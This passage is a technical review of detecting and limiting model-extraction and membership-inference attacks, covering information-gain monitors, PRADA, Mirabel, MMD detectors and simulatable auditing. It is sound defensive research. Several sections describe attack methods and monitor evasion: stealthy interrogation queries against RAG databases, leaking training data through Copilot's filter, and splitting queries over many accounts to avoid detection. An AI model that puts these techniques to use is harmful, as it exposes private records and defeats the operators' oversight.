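gain = (correlation with training data × information in training data) − (correlation with earlier queries × information in earlier queries)

"Information" here is the joint entropy of all the features. The gains for each class, divided by the total information in that class and weighted by how common the class is, give an extraction status for the whole model. The system then sets ε for the next answer to

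ε = √( p × (L_t − L) )

where L is the amount leaked so far, L_t is the owner's threshold, and p is a constant that depends on the total budget. In one of their examples, ε starts at 1, falls to 0.71 halfway to the threshold and 0.32 at nine-tenths of the way, and reaches zero at the threshold. For BDPL, this means that answers near the boundary are correct 84%, 79%, 70% and finally 50% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

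They compared their measure with Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor on a spam filter, with the alarm set at 60%. Their measure reached that threshold when the attacker's copy agreed with the original on 70% of test emails, while the older monitor reached it only at 90% agreement. Adding the noise kept the copies' accuracy between 50% and 60%, while attacks on models with fixed noise achieved more than 80%.

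The noise also makes the model less accurate for honest users. Depending on the settings, the protected model's accuracy ranged from about 84% to 96%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their defence slows extraction but doesn't prevent it, and that protecting the model's function should be the core task.

The correlation measure and the privacy cost from PATE can rank two users in opposite orders. Privacy cost is highest for unusual inputs, on which the voting models disagree. The correlation measure rises when queries resemble the training data. It is therefore more likely to detect an attacker who has realistic data, but also more likely to penalise a bank that scores real applicants.

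### Measuring how widely a user's queries range

Some later defences measure the variety of a user's queries instead of their privacy cost. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (2023) protects encoders, which turn inputs into lists of numbers for other models to use. It divides the space of possible outputs into "buckets" and adds more noise as a user's queries reach more of them.

Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025), in *ADAGE*, extend this to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as scientific papers linked by shared authors. The owner divides the training network into communities of closely connected items and records what fraction τ of them each user's queries have reached. The system then replaces the predicted label with a random one with probability

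1 / (1 + e^(10(1 − 2τ)))

This is 1.8% for a user who has covered 30% of the communities, 50% for one who has covered half, and 98% for one who has covered 70%. The approach resembles the coverage strategy of Kesarwani and colleagues, but it measures coverage of communities instead of the leaves of a tree.

In a test on a network of 3,025 papers in three subjects, the defence cut the accuracy of an attacker's copy from 88.5% to 36.9%, close to guessing. Users who stayed within a single community got answers that were 87% to 89% accurate, compared with 90% from the unprotected model. Fixed noise could not both stop the attacker and keep answers accurate for honest users. A small amount left the attacker's copy 87.5% accurate, and an amount large enough to ruin the copy reduced honest users' accuracy to 37%.

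Because realistic queries count towards coverage as much as strange ones, an attacker can't avoid the penalty just by sending inputs on which an ensemble would agree. But the penalty also falls on honest users with varied needs. Xu and colleagues consider such users rare, and suggest combining the measure with a model of each user's normal behaviour. They also tested attackers who knew the communities and sent most of their queries to one of them. When the target model returned lists of numbers instead of labels, the best copy these attackers made reached 55%, compared with 87% without the defence.

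### Graduated responses or a lockout?

Puzzles and increasing noise are graduated responses, so they harm an honest customer whose total looks suspicious less than a lockout would. The customer waits longer or gets less reliable answers, but keeps access. If the penalties apply to each user separately, an attacker can't use them to cut off everyone else. Puzzles are probably better than noise for honest users, who will notice a delay but may never find out that noise has changed a credit decision. *B4B* also mentions higher prices and enforced waiting times, but warns that telling users how long to wait could help an attacker work out how the system calculates penalties.

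The disadvantage is that a graduated response may never stop an attacker who is willing to pay to rent more computers, while an honest customer may have only a phone. *CAPoW* notes that researchers soon questioned whether proof of work could stop spam.

Splitting an attack over several accounts also reduces the penalty, because Dziedzic and colleagues make the puzzle-solving time grow exponentially with excess privacy cost. By their formula, a user whose privacy cost is 1,000 above normal gets a puzzle that takes about 830 times as long to solve as the one given to a user who is 100 above. Ten accounts that are each 100 above normal would together do far less work than one account that is 1,000 above. The researchers suggest calculating the penalty for each query separately to prevent this, but they didn't test it.

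Graduated responses also barely hinder early queries. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) criticises ADAGE for this, because a history of queries has to build up before the defence takes effect. A lockout based on a running total has the same weakness.

An owner can combine the two approaches. In the design by Yan and colleagues, the system adds more noise to its answers as a user nears the budget limit and stops answering at the limit. This gives honest customers some room for error and still limits how many answers one account can collect.

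## Can the signal detect membership inference?

A monitor designed for model extraction will probably miss membership inference, because a membership attacker needs far less information. Copying even a simple model, like the Amazon digit model, can take thousands of bits, so an owner might set an alarm at several hundred bits. Whether one patient's file was in the training data is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit, and the attacker may get most of it from a single query.

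Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor would not detect a membership inference attack that uses a single query. A tree trained on one answer has a single leaf, so its information gain and the user's extraction status are both zero. Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because a limit of one bit would stop honest customers after a query or two.

The total also measures information about the model rather than about individual patients. A detailed confidence score can provide many bits about the model while revealing almost nothing about any one patient. A single label can sometimes be enough to show whether a patient's file was in the training data. To detect membership inference, an operator would have to keep a separate total for each record.

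### Measuring what an answer reveals about one record

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. In one version, a coin toss decides whether the attacker is given a model trained with a certain record or one trained without it, and the attacker has to work out which. The attacker starts with even odds, so the secret is exactly one bit of information.

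Each answer multiplies the attacker's odds by a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × Pr[answer, if the record was in] / Pr[answer, if the record was out]

Suppose a hospital's model has a 60% chance of giving a certain answer if a patient's file was in the training data and a 20% chance if it wasn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3. An attacker who started at even odds and sees that answer is now 75% sure the file was in the data, an information gain of 0.19 bits. Azize and Basu (2024) show in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* that no attack on a given record can be more accurate than one based on this ratio.

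For a monitor, the factor by which an answer changes the odds of membership is a better measure than information gain, because real attackers rarely start with even odds. If an answer raises the probability that a patient was in the training data from 1% to 50%, the attacker's entropy rises from 0.08 bits to 1 bit. The information gain is −0.92 bits, although the patient has lost a great deal of privacy. The odds have risen by a factor of 99. An operator could add up the logarithms of these factors for each user and record, provided each factor takes account of the earlier answers.

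An owner can estimate how much a record affects a model by retraining the model without it. *Towards Measuring Membership Privacy* (Long, Bindschaedler and Gunter, 2017) compares the two models' confidence scores for the record and takes the natural logarithm of the largest ratio for any class. If a loan model gives an applicant a 10% chance of defaulting when trained with the applicant's record and 40% when trained without it, the ratio is 4 and the measure is 1.39. Long and colleagues suggest not publishing a classifier if the measure exceeds 1 for any record. In their tests on shopping and census data, no attack was more than 66.5% accurate on any individual when the measure was below 0.5, but their attacks were almost always more than 90% accurate when it was above 4.

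This measure can miss some leaks because it treats a confidence score as the probability of an answer, while most interfaces return the score itself. If the default score were 0.10 with the record and 0.11 without it, the measure would be only about 0.1, but an attacker who could reproduce both models exactly would immediately know which one produced the score.

Training a new model for every record also takes a lot of computation. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) needs less. *Canary in a Coalmine* (Wen, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) uses it as a baseline. The attacker trains a set of shadow models on random halves of a dataset, so that each record is in the training data of about half of them. For the record being tested, the attacker takes each model's confidence in the correct class, p, rescales it as ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the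 record and another to the rest. Finally, the attacker queries the target model with the record and compares the heights of the two curves at the target model's score.

For example, suppose the curves are centred on 4 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model is 97% confident, its rescaled score is 3.48 and the ratio is 2.6. An operator could do the same calculation, with the advantage of knowing the real training data.

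Some records leak much more than others. Azize and Basu worked out the leakage exactly for a simple case, in which someone publishes the averages of many measurements. A record's leakage score is

(1/n) × Σ ( (record's value − mean) / standard deviation )²

where n is the number of records and the sum runs over the measurements. If a hospital publishes the averages of 100 measurements for 1,000 patients, a patient who is one standard deviation from the mean on each has a score of 0.1. The best possible attack on that patient would be right about 56% of the time. For a patient who is three standard deviations from every mean, the score is 0.9 and the attack would be right about 68% of the time.

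Trained models also leak more about some records than others. When Ye and colleagues looked only at the most vulnerable records, their strongest attack ranked a member above a non-member with a probability of up to 0.984, where guessing would give 0.5. A monitor that averaged leakage over all records could therefore miss the patients most at risk.

### How differential privacy limits the attacker

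Differential privacy puts a ceiling on the likelihood ratio. If δ is zero, the answers covered by a given ε cannot change the odds by more than a factor of e^ε, whatever the attacker knows about the other records. An attacker who starts with even odds can therefore be at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

sure that a record was in the training data. With ε = 1, this is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%. The attacker still has 0.84 bits of uncertainty and has gained at most 0.16 bits.

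| ε | Largest change in the odds | Highest confidence from even odds | Largest information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 0.16 bits |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% | 0.47 bits |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 0.94 bits |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 0.999 bits |

An owner can also add the noise during training, so that the model satisfies differential privacy. The ceiling then applies to any number of queries from any number of accounts, because the answers can't reveal more about a record than the model contains. The operator wouldn't need to monitor membership queries. But Long and colleagues point out that some models can't easily be trained this way, and that others lose too much accuracy.

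The guarantee can also fail if the owner overlooks part of the system. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed this with a routine step, the removal of near-duplicates from the training data. They chose a target image and added 256 altered copies of it to the dataset. Which copies the software deleted depended on whether the target was there. A single image therefore changed 256 training examples, while the privacy calculation assumed it could change only one. With a nominal ε of 1, the true value was at least 7.5, which would allow an attacker to be 99.9% sure whether the target was in the dataset.

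### What the attacks leave in the logs

Many membership inference attacks leave almost no evidence in the operator's logs. In the attacks by Shokri and colleagues and the basic version of LiRA, the attacker trains shadow models elsewhere and sends the target record only once. *Sampling Attacks* (2020) describes a simpler attack without shadow models, in which the attacker guesses that a record is a member if the highest probability in the answer is large enough. Each of these queries is logged as an ordinary request about a plausible patient or loan applicant. The survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021) notes that such attacks are hard to detect because the service treats the attacker as a benign user.

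Other attacks send many slightly altered copies of the record. *MIST* (2023) describes one in which the attacker adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the model's error is higher on the altered copies than on the original. If this happens often enough, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Wen and colleagues used their shadow models to design altered images that would best distinguish models trained with the target from models trained without it. They compared this attack with LiRA, which uses the original image or simple variations of it, with both attacks set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members. The designed images raised the share of members identified from 17.8% to 22.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 53.9% to 56.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. A detector that stopped only the designed images would therefore lower the share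 of members an attacker could identify by just a few percentage points.

Near-copies matter more when the interface returns only labels. The attacker can then search for the smallest change to the record that changes the model's label. *MIST* explains that if this change is large, the attacker takes it as a sign of membership. Someone investigating a loan applicant might lower the applicant's income in small steps, then adjust the age. The resulting series of almost identical applicants should be easy to notice.

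But an attacker who sees only labels doesn't have to do this. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) describes an attack that checks whether the model classifies the record correctly, which takes one query if the attacker knows the true class. The shopping model that Shokri and colleagues attacked was right on 99.9% of its training records and 66% of new ones. If half the records are members, guessing "member" whenever the model is right, and "non-member" otherwise, succeeds (99.9% + 34%) / 2 = 67% of the time. Withholding confidence scores therefore leaves attackers with a choice between a weaker attack and one that is easier to detect.

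Several published detectors look for near-copies. Debenedetti and colleagues describe "stateful" detectors, which keep a history of queries and raise an alarm when too many are alike. One, by Li and colleagues, stores a fuzzy fingerprint of every recent query from all users and rejects any new query that is too similar to a stored one. It is meant to stop evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input until the model misclassifies it. The detector should also catch the label-only membership attack, which uses the same kind of search, but this is an inference from how the detector works, not a test result.

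### Mirabel: detecting queries about one document

The clearest attempt to detect membership queries protects the documents used in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) rather than training data. In RAG, a language model answers questions with the help of documents from a separate database, such as a company's contracts or a clinic's patient records. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that membership attackers now also try to find out whether these databases contain a particular document. These attacks can be easier than attacks on training data because the system passes the relevant documents directly to the model.

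Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, present a detector called Mirabel. It relies on the idea that an attacker's query resembles one document far more than any other, while an honest question is usually moderately similar to several. For each query, the system:

1. converts the query into a list of numbers and calculates its cosine similarity with every document, which many retrieval systems do already;
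2. sets aside the highest similarity and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the others;
3. calculates a threshold τ and compares the highest similarity with it;
4. if the highest similarity exceeds τ, hides that document from the language model and answers from the next most similar ones.

Even if none of the documents is the target of an attack, one of them has to be the most similar to the query, and the larger the database, the more similar it is likely to be. To allow for this, Choi and colleagues use the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. With n documents, the threshold is

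τ = μ + σ√(2 ln n) + cσ / √(2 ln n), where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ))

The operator chooses ρ, roughly the share of ordinary queries that should exceed the threshold by chance. Choi and colleagues set it at 0.05, which makes c about 2.97. If a database has 10,000 documents and a query's similarities have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.40 + 0.215 + 0.035 = 0.65. A query with a similarity of 0.80 to one document would trigger the defence.

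The researchers tested Mirabel against three attacks. S²MIA gives the system the first half of a document and asks for the rest. MBA hides some of the document's words and asks the system to fill them in. IA, the "interrogation attack", is designed to be stealthy and asks 30 natural-sounding questions that are hard to answer without the document. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o to identify suspicious queries. The table shows, for three collections of medical and scientific texts, what share of the attack queries about documents in the database each detector caught.

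| Attack | Detector | NFCorpus | SCIDOCS | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA | GPT-4o | 96.2% | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| S²MIA | Mirabel | 100% | 99.2% | 93.0% |
| MBA | GPT-4o | 98.6% | 98.6% | 98.0% |
| MBA | Mirabel | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| IA | GPT-4o | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
| IA | Mirabel | 89.6% | 92.8% | 67.0% |

(Choi and colleagues' own table appears to have some of the columns for Mirabel and IA in the wrong order. The figures here follow the only order in which they are consistent with each other.)

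GPT-4o detected the two attacks with unnatural wording but almost never detected IA. Mirabel detected most IA queries because it uses what the query is about rather than how it is worded. Hiding the documents also worked well. Averaged over the three collections, IA's accuracy fell from about 85% to 53%, where guessing would give 50%. MBA's fell from about 87% to 59%, and S²MIA's from 64% to 52%.

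The false-alarm rate was much higher than 5% on two datasets. Choi and colleagues' results imply that, in a test with equal numbers of attack and honest queries, Mirabel flagged about 25% of honest queries on NFCorpus and 26% on SCIDOCS, but none of the 50 on TREC-COVID. The false alarms probably occurred because honest questions often have one document that answers them best.

A false alarm usually does little harm, because the user still gets an answer from other documents. On a set of trivia questions, the system answered correctly 70% of the time with Mirabel, 73% without it, and 25.5% with differential privacy instead. The harm would be greater if the answer were in only one document, as when a patient asks a clinic's chatbot about a test result.

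*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested Mirabel against a newer attack called MEntA. The attacker asks a few broad questions, such as what technique a paper proposes and what evidence it gives. The attacker then splits each reply into separate claims and uses another model to check whether the target document supports them. If the document supports many of the claims, it is probably in the database. With five questions per document, the attack ranked a document in the database above one outside it with a probability of up to 0.991. GPT-4 caught about 6% of MEntA's queries. Mirabel caught more, but flagged up to 88% of honest queries.

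Nguyen and colleagues used the same three collections as Choi and colleagues, so the difference in false alarms must come from something else in the set-up, perhaps the software that converts text into numbers. An operator would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own system before relying on Mirabel.

An attacker who knows how Mirabel works might also exploit it by comparing the answers to two queries, one that quotes a document closely and one that asks about the same facts more loosely. If the document is in the database, the system hides it when answering the first query but may answer the second in detail. If the document is absent, the two answers should be similar. A large difference would therefore suggest that the document is in the database. Choi and colleagues tested Mirabel on existing attacks, which don't make this comparison.

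### Has anyone used information gain to detect membership queries?

No published system appears to have used information gain itself to detect membership queries. Mirabel measures similarity to a document, and stateful detectors measure similarity between queries. Long and colleagues, like Azize and Basu, measure how much a model or statistic leaks, but their measures don't identify which users are attacking it. Bosch has patent claims about an information-gain module, but they concern copying rather than membership inference.

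The system by Zhu and colleagues comes closest. It limits membership inference by using mutual information to decide how much noise to add to everyone's answers, but it isn't designed to identify attackers. Nguyen and colleagues take the attacker's role and aim to maximise the information gained per query.

In principle, a detector could still use the likelihood ratio. The operator could train a set of reference models, as in LiRA, and use them to estimate how far each answer moves the odds for the training records most similar to the input. For each of those records, the operator would then add the logarithm of the ratio to the user's total. An alarm set at ln 2.7, or about 1, would go off when a user's odds for any one record had changed by a factor of 2.7.

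The operator could miss attacks by checking only for exact matches. Long and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which query the target record, from indirect ones, which query something else. They proved that direct attacks are always the most effective against some simple models, including naive Bayes classifiers and random decision trees. But with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input according to the most similar training records, a query about a different applicant can sometimes reveal more than a query about the target.

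Timing is a bigger problem. Extraction usually takes many queries, so an operator can wait for a total to build up before acting. In membership inference, the first answer may contain most of the information. The operator therefore has to calculate the ratio before replying, and withhold or change the answer if the ratio is too high.

### A refusal can reveal membership

Refusing to answer a query may reveal more than answering it. Suppose a hospital's monitor checks patients in the training data and refuses any query whose answer would change the attacker's odds that one of them was included by more than a factor of 2.7. The monitor has no reason to check patients who were not in the training data, so a refusal would reveal that the patient was probably in it. An answer might have moved the attacker from 50% to 75% confidence, while the refusal could bring near certainty. Noise, delays and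 lockouts can leak membership in the same way if the attacker notices them.

Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with a filter that users can turn on to block output matching its training data. If Copilot completes a passage correctly with the filter off but not with it on, the passage was probably in the training data. The researchers tested changes that programmers had made to a popular software project over several years. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce every change made after October 2021, which suggests that its training data ended around then.

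A filter that users can't turn off leaks too. The attacker repeats the passage several times in the prompt, so that any capable model would continue it. If the model doesn't, the filter has almost certainly intervened. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to recover private security keys one piece at a time. They added 1,000 keys to the filter's list of blocked text and recovered about 90% of them, with roughly 340,000 queries on average. The language models had never seen the keys, so the entire leak came from the filter, which was meant to protect privacy.

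### Simulatable auditing

Database researchers encountered the same problem when deciding which statistics about confidential records to release. Suppose a database has revealed that three employees' salaries total 150,000, and a user now asks for the highest salary. If it is 50,000, all three must earn exactly 50,000, so the database refuses to answer. It would have answered if the highest salary were above 50,000, so the user can infer all three salaries from the refusal.

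Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013), in *Denials leak information*, propose simulatable auditing, in which the system decides whether to answer using only the new query and the earlier queries and answers, not the secret data. It refuses if answering could cause a breach in any possible dataset consistent with what the user has already learned. The user could have done the same calculation, so the refusal gives them no new information.

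In the salary example, the system would always refuse to reveal the highest salary, because three salaries of 50,000 are consistent with the known total. The method's main drawback is that it refuses some harmless queries. If the salaries were 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000, revealing the highest would not tell the user what any particular employee earned, but the system would still refuse.

Requiring that a breach be impossible in every consistent dataset can rule out many queries. Kenthapadi and colleagues therefore also give a probabilistic definition, under which the answers must not greatly change the probability that a secret value lies in any small interval. This resembles a limit on how far an answer moves the odds of membership. They show how to apply simulatable auditing to maximum and sum queries, but reasoning about every training set that could have produced a neural network's answers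 would be much harder.

Another way to deal with the problem, proposed in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2014), is to work out what each refusal reveals and take that into account in later decisions. *Query Auditing*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture, suggests adding noise or using cryptographic methods instead of refusing queries.

A detector that looks for near-copies within a single account meets the simulatable standard, because its decision depends only on queries the user has sent. Pooling queries from all accounts helps to catch colluding accounts, but the detector then no longer meets the standard. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a detector, built by Li and colleagues. They sent it 1,000 images to represent other users' queries, then sent the same images again along with 1,000 new ones. The detector rejected all the repeated images and none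 of the new ones, so an attacker could tell with perfect accuracy which images someone else had already sent.

An operator could also design a simulatable version of the likelihood-ratio detector. For every input, the system would estimate how much the answer would differ with and without a matching record in the training data, whether or not there was one, and refuse to answer if the difference was too large. It would have to use reference models trained on public data, since any use of the private training data could make the decision to refuse depend on the secret.

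This would stop many single-query attacks without revealing membership, but training reference models for each new input would take a lot of computation. The refusals would also mainly affect people with unusual records, since those records change a model most. A patient with a rare combination of symptoms might be unable to get an answer from a diagnostic model even if the hospital had never used that patient's data.

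## Can the signal tell attackers from honest users?

Honest customers can gain as much information about a model as an attacker does. Suppose a bank asks the lender with 1,024 possible income cut-offs about 100 real applicants, whose incomes fall at random across the whole range. The answers give the bank, on average, about 6 of the 10 bits needed to identify the cut-off, although it only wanted 100 credit decisions. An attacker who halves the remaining range with each query gains 6 bits from six queries. An alarm set at 5 bits would usually go off for both.

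An operator could divide the total information gain by the number of queries, which gives 1 bit per query for the attacker and 0.06 for the bank. But new customers also learn quickly at first. The bank's first query gains 0.72 bits on average. And an attacker who sends a file of real applicants learns at the same speed as the bank.

The puzzle experiments by Dziedzic and colleagues show the same thing with real models. Their honest user sent 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits, and a copy trained on the answers was 98.4% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the original. An attacker using realistic images had a privacy cost of 0.256 per query, almost the same as the honest user's 0.258. On house numbers, a copy trained on 24,000 answers was 95.6% accurate for the honest user and 92.5% accurate for an attacker using unrelated photographs. The attacker's privacy cost was twice as high, so the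 honest user looked less suspicious despite being able to build the better copy.

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, similarly warned that the monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues might have a high false-alarm rate, because an honest customer can explore large areas of the input space. No published study appears to have measured that rate.

An owner who uses the total to ban attackers needs to know which customers are honest, but one who uses it to cap what any one customer can learn, or to charge for it, does not.

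### Why most flagged accounts belong to honest users

Attackers are usually rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest users. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to attackers. A detector that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag 47.5 attackers and 999.5 honest users on average. Fewer than 5% of these 1,047 accounts belong to attackers. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each account, checking them all takes about 175 hours.

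In general, the share of flagged accounts that belong to attackers is

d × p / ( d × p + f × (1 − p) )

where p is the share of all accounts that belong to attackers, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Catching every attacker would raise the share only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more. At 0.1%, the upper limit Anthropic has published for its own defences, 32% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers. At 0.01%, 83% would.

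Repeated checks flag more honest users. If a detector runs every week and each honest account has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it will flag about 41% of honest accounts at least once in a year. In practice, the same unusual customers would probably trigger it repeatedly, so the false alarms would fall on fewer accounts.

### Detectors that look only at the inputs

Most published detectors check whether a user's queries look unusual, rather than estimating what the user has learned. They usually examine a long series of queries, because honest users also send the occasional strange input. Pal and colleagues gave this reason for testing 100 queries at a time in VarDetect, and added that an alarm for every odd query would overwhelm a security team.

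PRADA, by Juuti and colleagues, was an early detector of this kind for neural networks. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client that received the same label. The researchers expected an honest client's distances to roughly follow a bell curve. The attackers they considered start with a few real images and generate more by altering them in fixed-size steps, which produces clusters of similar distances. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it scores from 0 to 1 how closely they follow a bell curve, and raises an alarm if the score is too low.

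On a model that recognised digits, PRADA detected all three attacks with no false alarms. It detected two within 140 queries and the third, a slower attack, after 5,560. On a model that recognised traffic signs, the threshold that caught all four attacks also caused many false alarms when an honest client sent successive photographs of the same sign, as a car would while driving towards it.

PRADA's results also show that published false-alarm rates are difficult to compare, because a rate that is low per block of queries can be very high per client. Juuti and colleagues divided each honest client's queries into blocks of 50 and counted the blocks that contained an alarm. With one threshold for the traffic-sign model, 0.6% of blocks contained one. A client who sends 6,000 queries fills 120 blocks and, if alarms were independent, would have a 51% chance of triggering at least one.

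The PRADA detector relies on attackers generating artificial queries. *HODA* (2021), a paper on another detector, notes that PRADA fails against attackers who use natural images. Zobal's 2026 thesis, *Krádež modelů strojového učení pomocí dotazování* ("Stealing Machine Learning Models via Query Probing"), compared PRADA with two other detectors and found that no single method worked in every attack scenario.

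### Comparing a window of queries with past traffic

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a test for language models that checks whether a window of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, differs as a group from past honest traffic.

An existing language tool first converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings have similar lists. The detector then compares the window with a sample of past queries using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

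MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, a query is about as similar to those in the other set as to those in its own, and the result is close to zero. The result is larger if the window contains many questions on an unusual subject. Liu and colleagues compared many pairs of honest samples and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the pairs stayed below, so the operator needs no examples of attacks.

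The researchers tested 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic. The attackers sent medical questions, reading-comprehension questions or text derived from Wikipedia, and the honest queries included film reviews, news stories and real medical questions to a chatbot. For comparison, the researchers adapted six other detectors to the same data. The table shows the share of windows each detector flagged at each proportion of attack traffic.

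| Detector | Honest traffic only | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | Attack only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
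| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, caught more of the windows with 5% attack queries than MMD did. But it also flagged 14.2% of honest windows, so the two detection rates are not directly comparable. PRADA in its original form flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so it couldn't distinguish the two groups.

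MMD needs many queries to work well. In a separate experiment on five of the combinations, it caught 74% of windows in which attackers sent 5% of 1,500 queries, but only 1% when the window held 100 queries. An operator would therefore have to combine many small accounts into one window, and an alarm would show that something in the window was unusual without identifying the account responsible.

The false-alarm rate of 0.3% is probably lower than an operator would see. Liu and colleagues split each set of honest queries at random, using 80% as past traffic and 20% for testing, so the honest users in the test had the same interests as those in the reference sample. Real customers' interests change from week to week. When Snigdha Chandan Khilar ran the same kind of test on real weeks of chatbot traffic, with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the actual rate was 11.6%.

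Past traffic may also contain attacks that nobody noticed. When Liu and colleagues replaced 5% of the reference sample with attack queries, the detector flagged 63% of honest windows, because honest traffic looked unusual by comparison. Pal and colleagues suggest retraining VarDetect on the queries of users it has wrongly flagged, but a reviewer who mistook an attacker for an honest user would teach the detector to accept the attack.

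### Has anyone compared information gain with these detectors?

No published study appears to compare information gain directly with detectors that use only the inputs. None of the six alternatives that Liu and colleagues tested measures information gain. CAP comes closest because it scores how widely a user's queries range, much like the coverage strategy of Kesarwani and colleagues. In its original form, CAP's score flagged 1.9% of honest traffic but only 21.4% of attacks. This is weak evidence about information gain because CAP measures coverage instead and was built to change a model's answers.

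Other researchers have discussed this comparison but haven't made it. In 2019 Pal and colleagues speculated that the monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues might detect their attack on image classifiers, but that an informed attacker could avoid detection by choosing less informative queries. Dziedzic and colleagues described PRADA's weaknesses but didn't test it against their privacy cost measure. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* states that monitoring based on information theory has stronger theoretical guarantees but requires more computation, and gives no results to support the comparison. One of the survey's main examples, QUEEN, makes answers less informative instead of identifying attackers.

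A fair comparison of information gain with detectors that look for unusual inputs would run both on the same traffic, include honest customers who use the model heavily, and set every threshold to give the same false-alarm rate. Information gain would probably do better on honest users whose inputs are odd but uninformative. For example, a customer who keeps sending the same blurred photograph may trigger a detector that looks for unusual inputs, but learns nothing after the first answer. Neither kind of detector would have an obvious way to identify an attacker who uses realistic data.

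### Splitting an attack over many accounts

A limit of τ bits per account can't stop an attacker who has enough accounts. If copying a model takes B bits, the attacker needs at least B/τ accounts. At ten binary digits per parameter, the Amazon digit model described earlier contains 6,500 bits, so with a limit of 100 bits an attacker would need at least 65 accounts. An attacker with 24,000 accounts would need only 0.27 bits from each. To stop that attack, the operator would have to set the limit below 0.27 bits. A single evenly balanced yes-or-no answer provides one bit, so honest customers couldn't use the service.

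Attackers can also evade detectors that examine each account's inputs by spreading their queries over many accounts. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *AI Model Extraction Attacks*, built an open-source simulator called CerberusAI and used it to test one such detector, PRADA, on a digit-recognition model. When all 2,500 queries in a simulated attack came from one account, PRADA flagged 46% of them and no honest queries. When the attacker spread them over 400 accounts, PRADA caught none, because each account sent only six or seven queries, too few for the test to begin.

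The researchers then applied PRADA to the queries from all the accounts combined. It flagged 83% of the attack queries, again with no false alarms. But this worked only while the attack dominated the traffic. When 99% of the queries were honest, PRADA flagged 99% of the attack queries, but only 1% of the queries it flagged came from the attack. Since 1% of all the queries came from the attack, flagging every query would have done about as well.

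Schwarzer and colleagues conclude that future monitors should measure how much information queries extract, given what the model has already revealed to all its users. This is essentially a pooled version of information gain. They didn't build or test such a monitor.

### Adding up gains across accounts

The simplest way to pool information is to add up every account's gain, as Bosch proposes for accounts whose inputs look suspicious. The sum overstates the accounts' combined gain, because several accounts may obtain the same information.

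For a deterministic model, the proof takes a few lines. Let A be the answers that one account receives and B the answers that another receives, and suppose that neither account chooses its queries in light of the other's answers. The parameters determine every answer, so the expected gain from a set of answers is simply their entropy. The accounts gain H(A) and H(B) separately and H(A, B) together. The joint entropy is

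H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B | A)

where H(B | A) is the average uncertainty about B that remains once A is known. Knowing A can't increase the average uncertainty about B, so H(B | A) ≤ H(B), and therefore

H(A, B) ≤ H(A) + H(B)

Adding accounts one at a time extends the result to any number of accounts. The sum is correct only if the accounts' answers are independent. For two accounts, it is too high by I(A; B), the mutual information between their answers.

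Adding up each customer's information gain can greatly overstate what the customers know together. Suppose 10,000 customers each ask the lender about an applicant in the middle of the income range. Each customer gains 1 bit, so the sum is 10,000 bits, a thousand times the information in the secret, but together they still know only 1 bit. An alarm set at 1,000 bits would go off just because many people had asked the same question.

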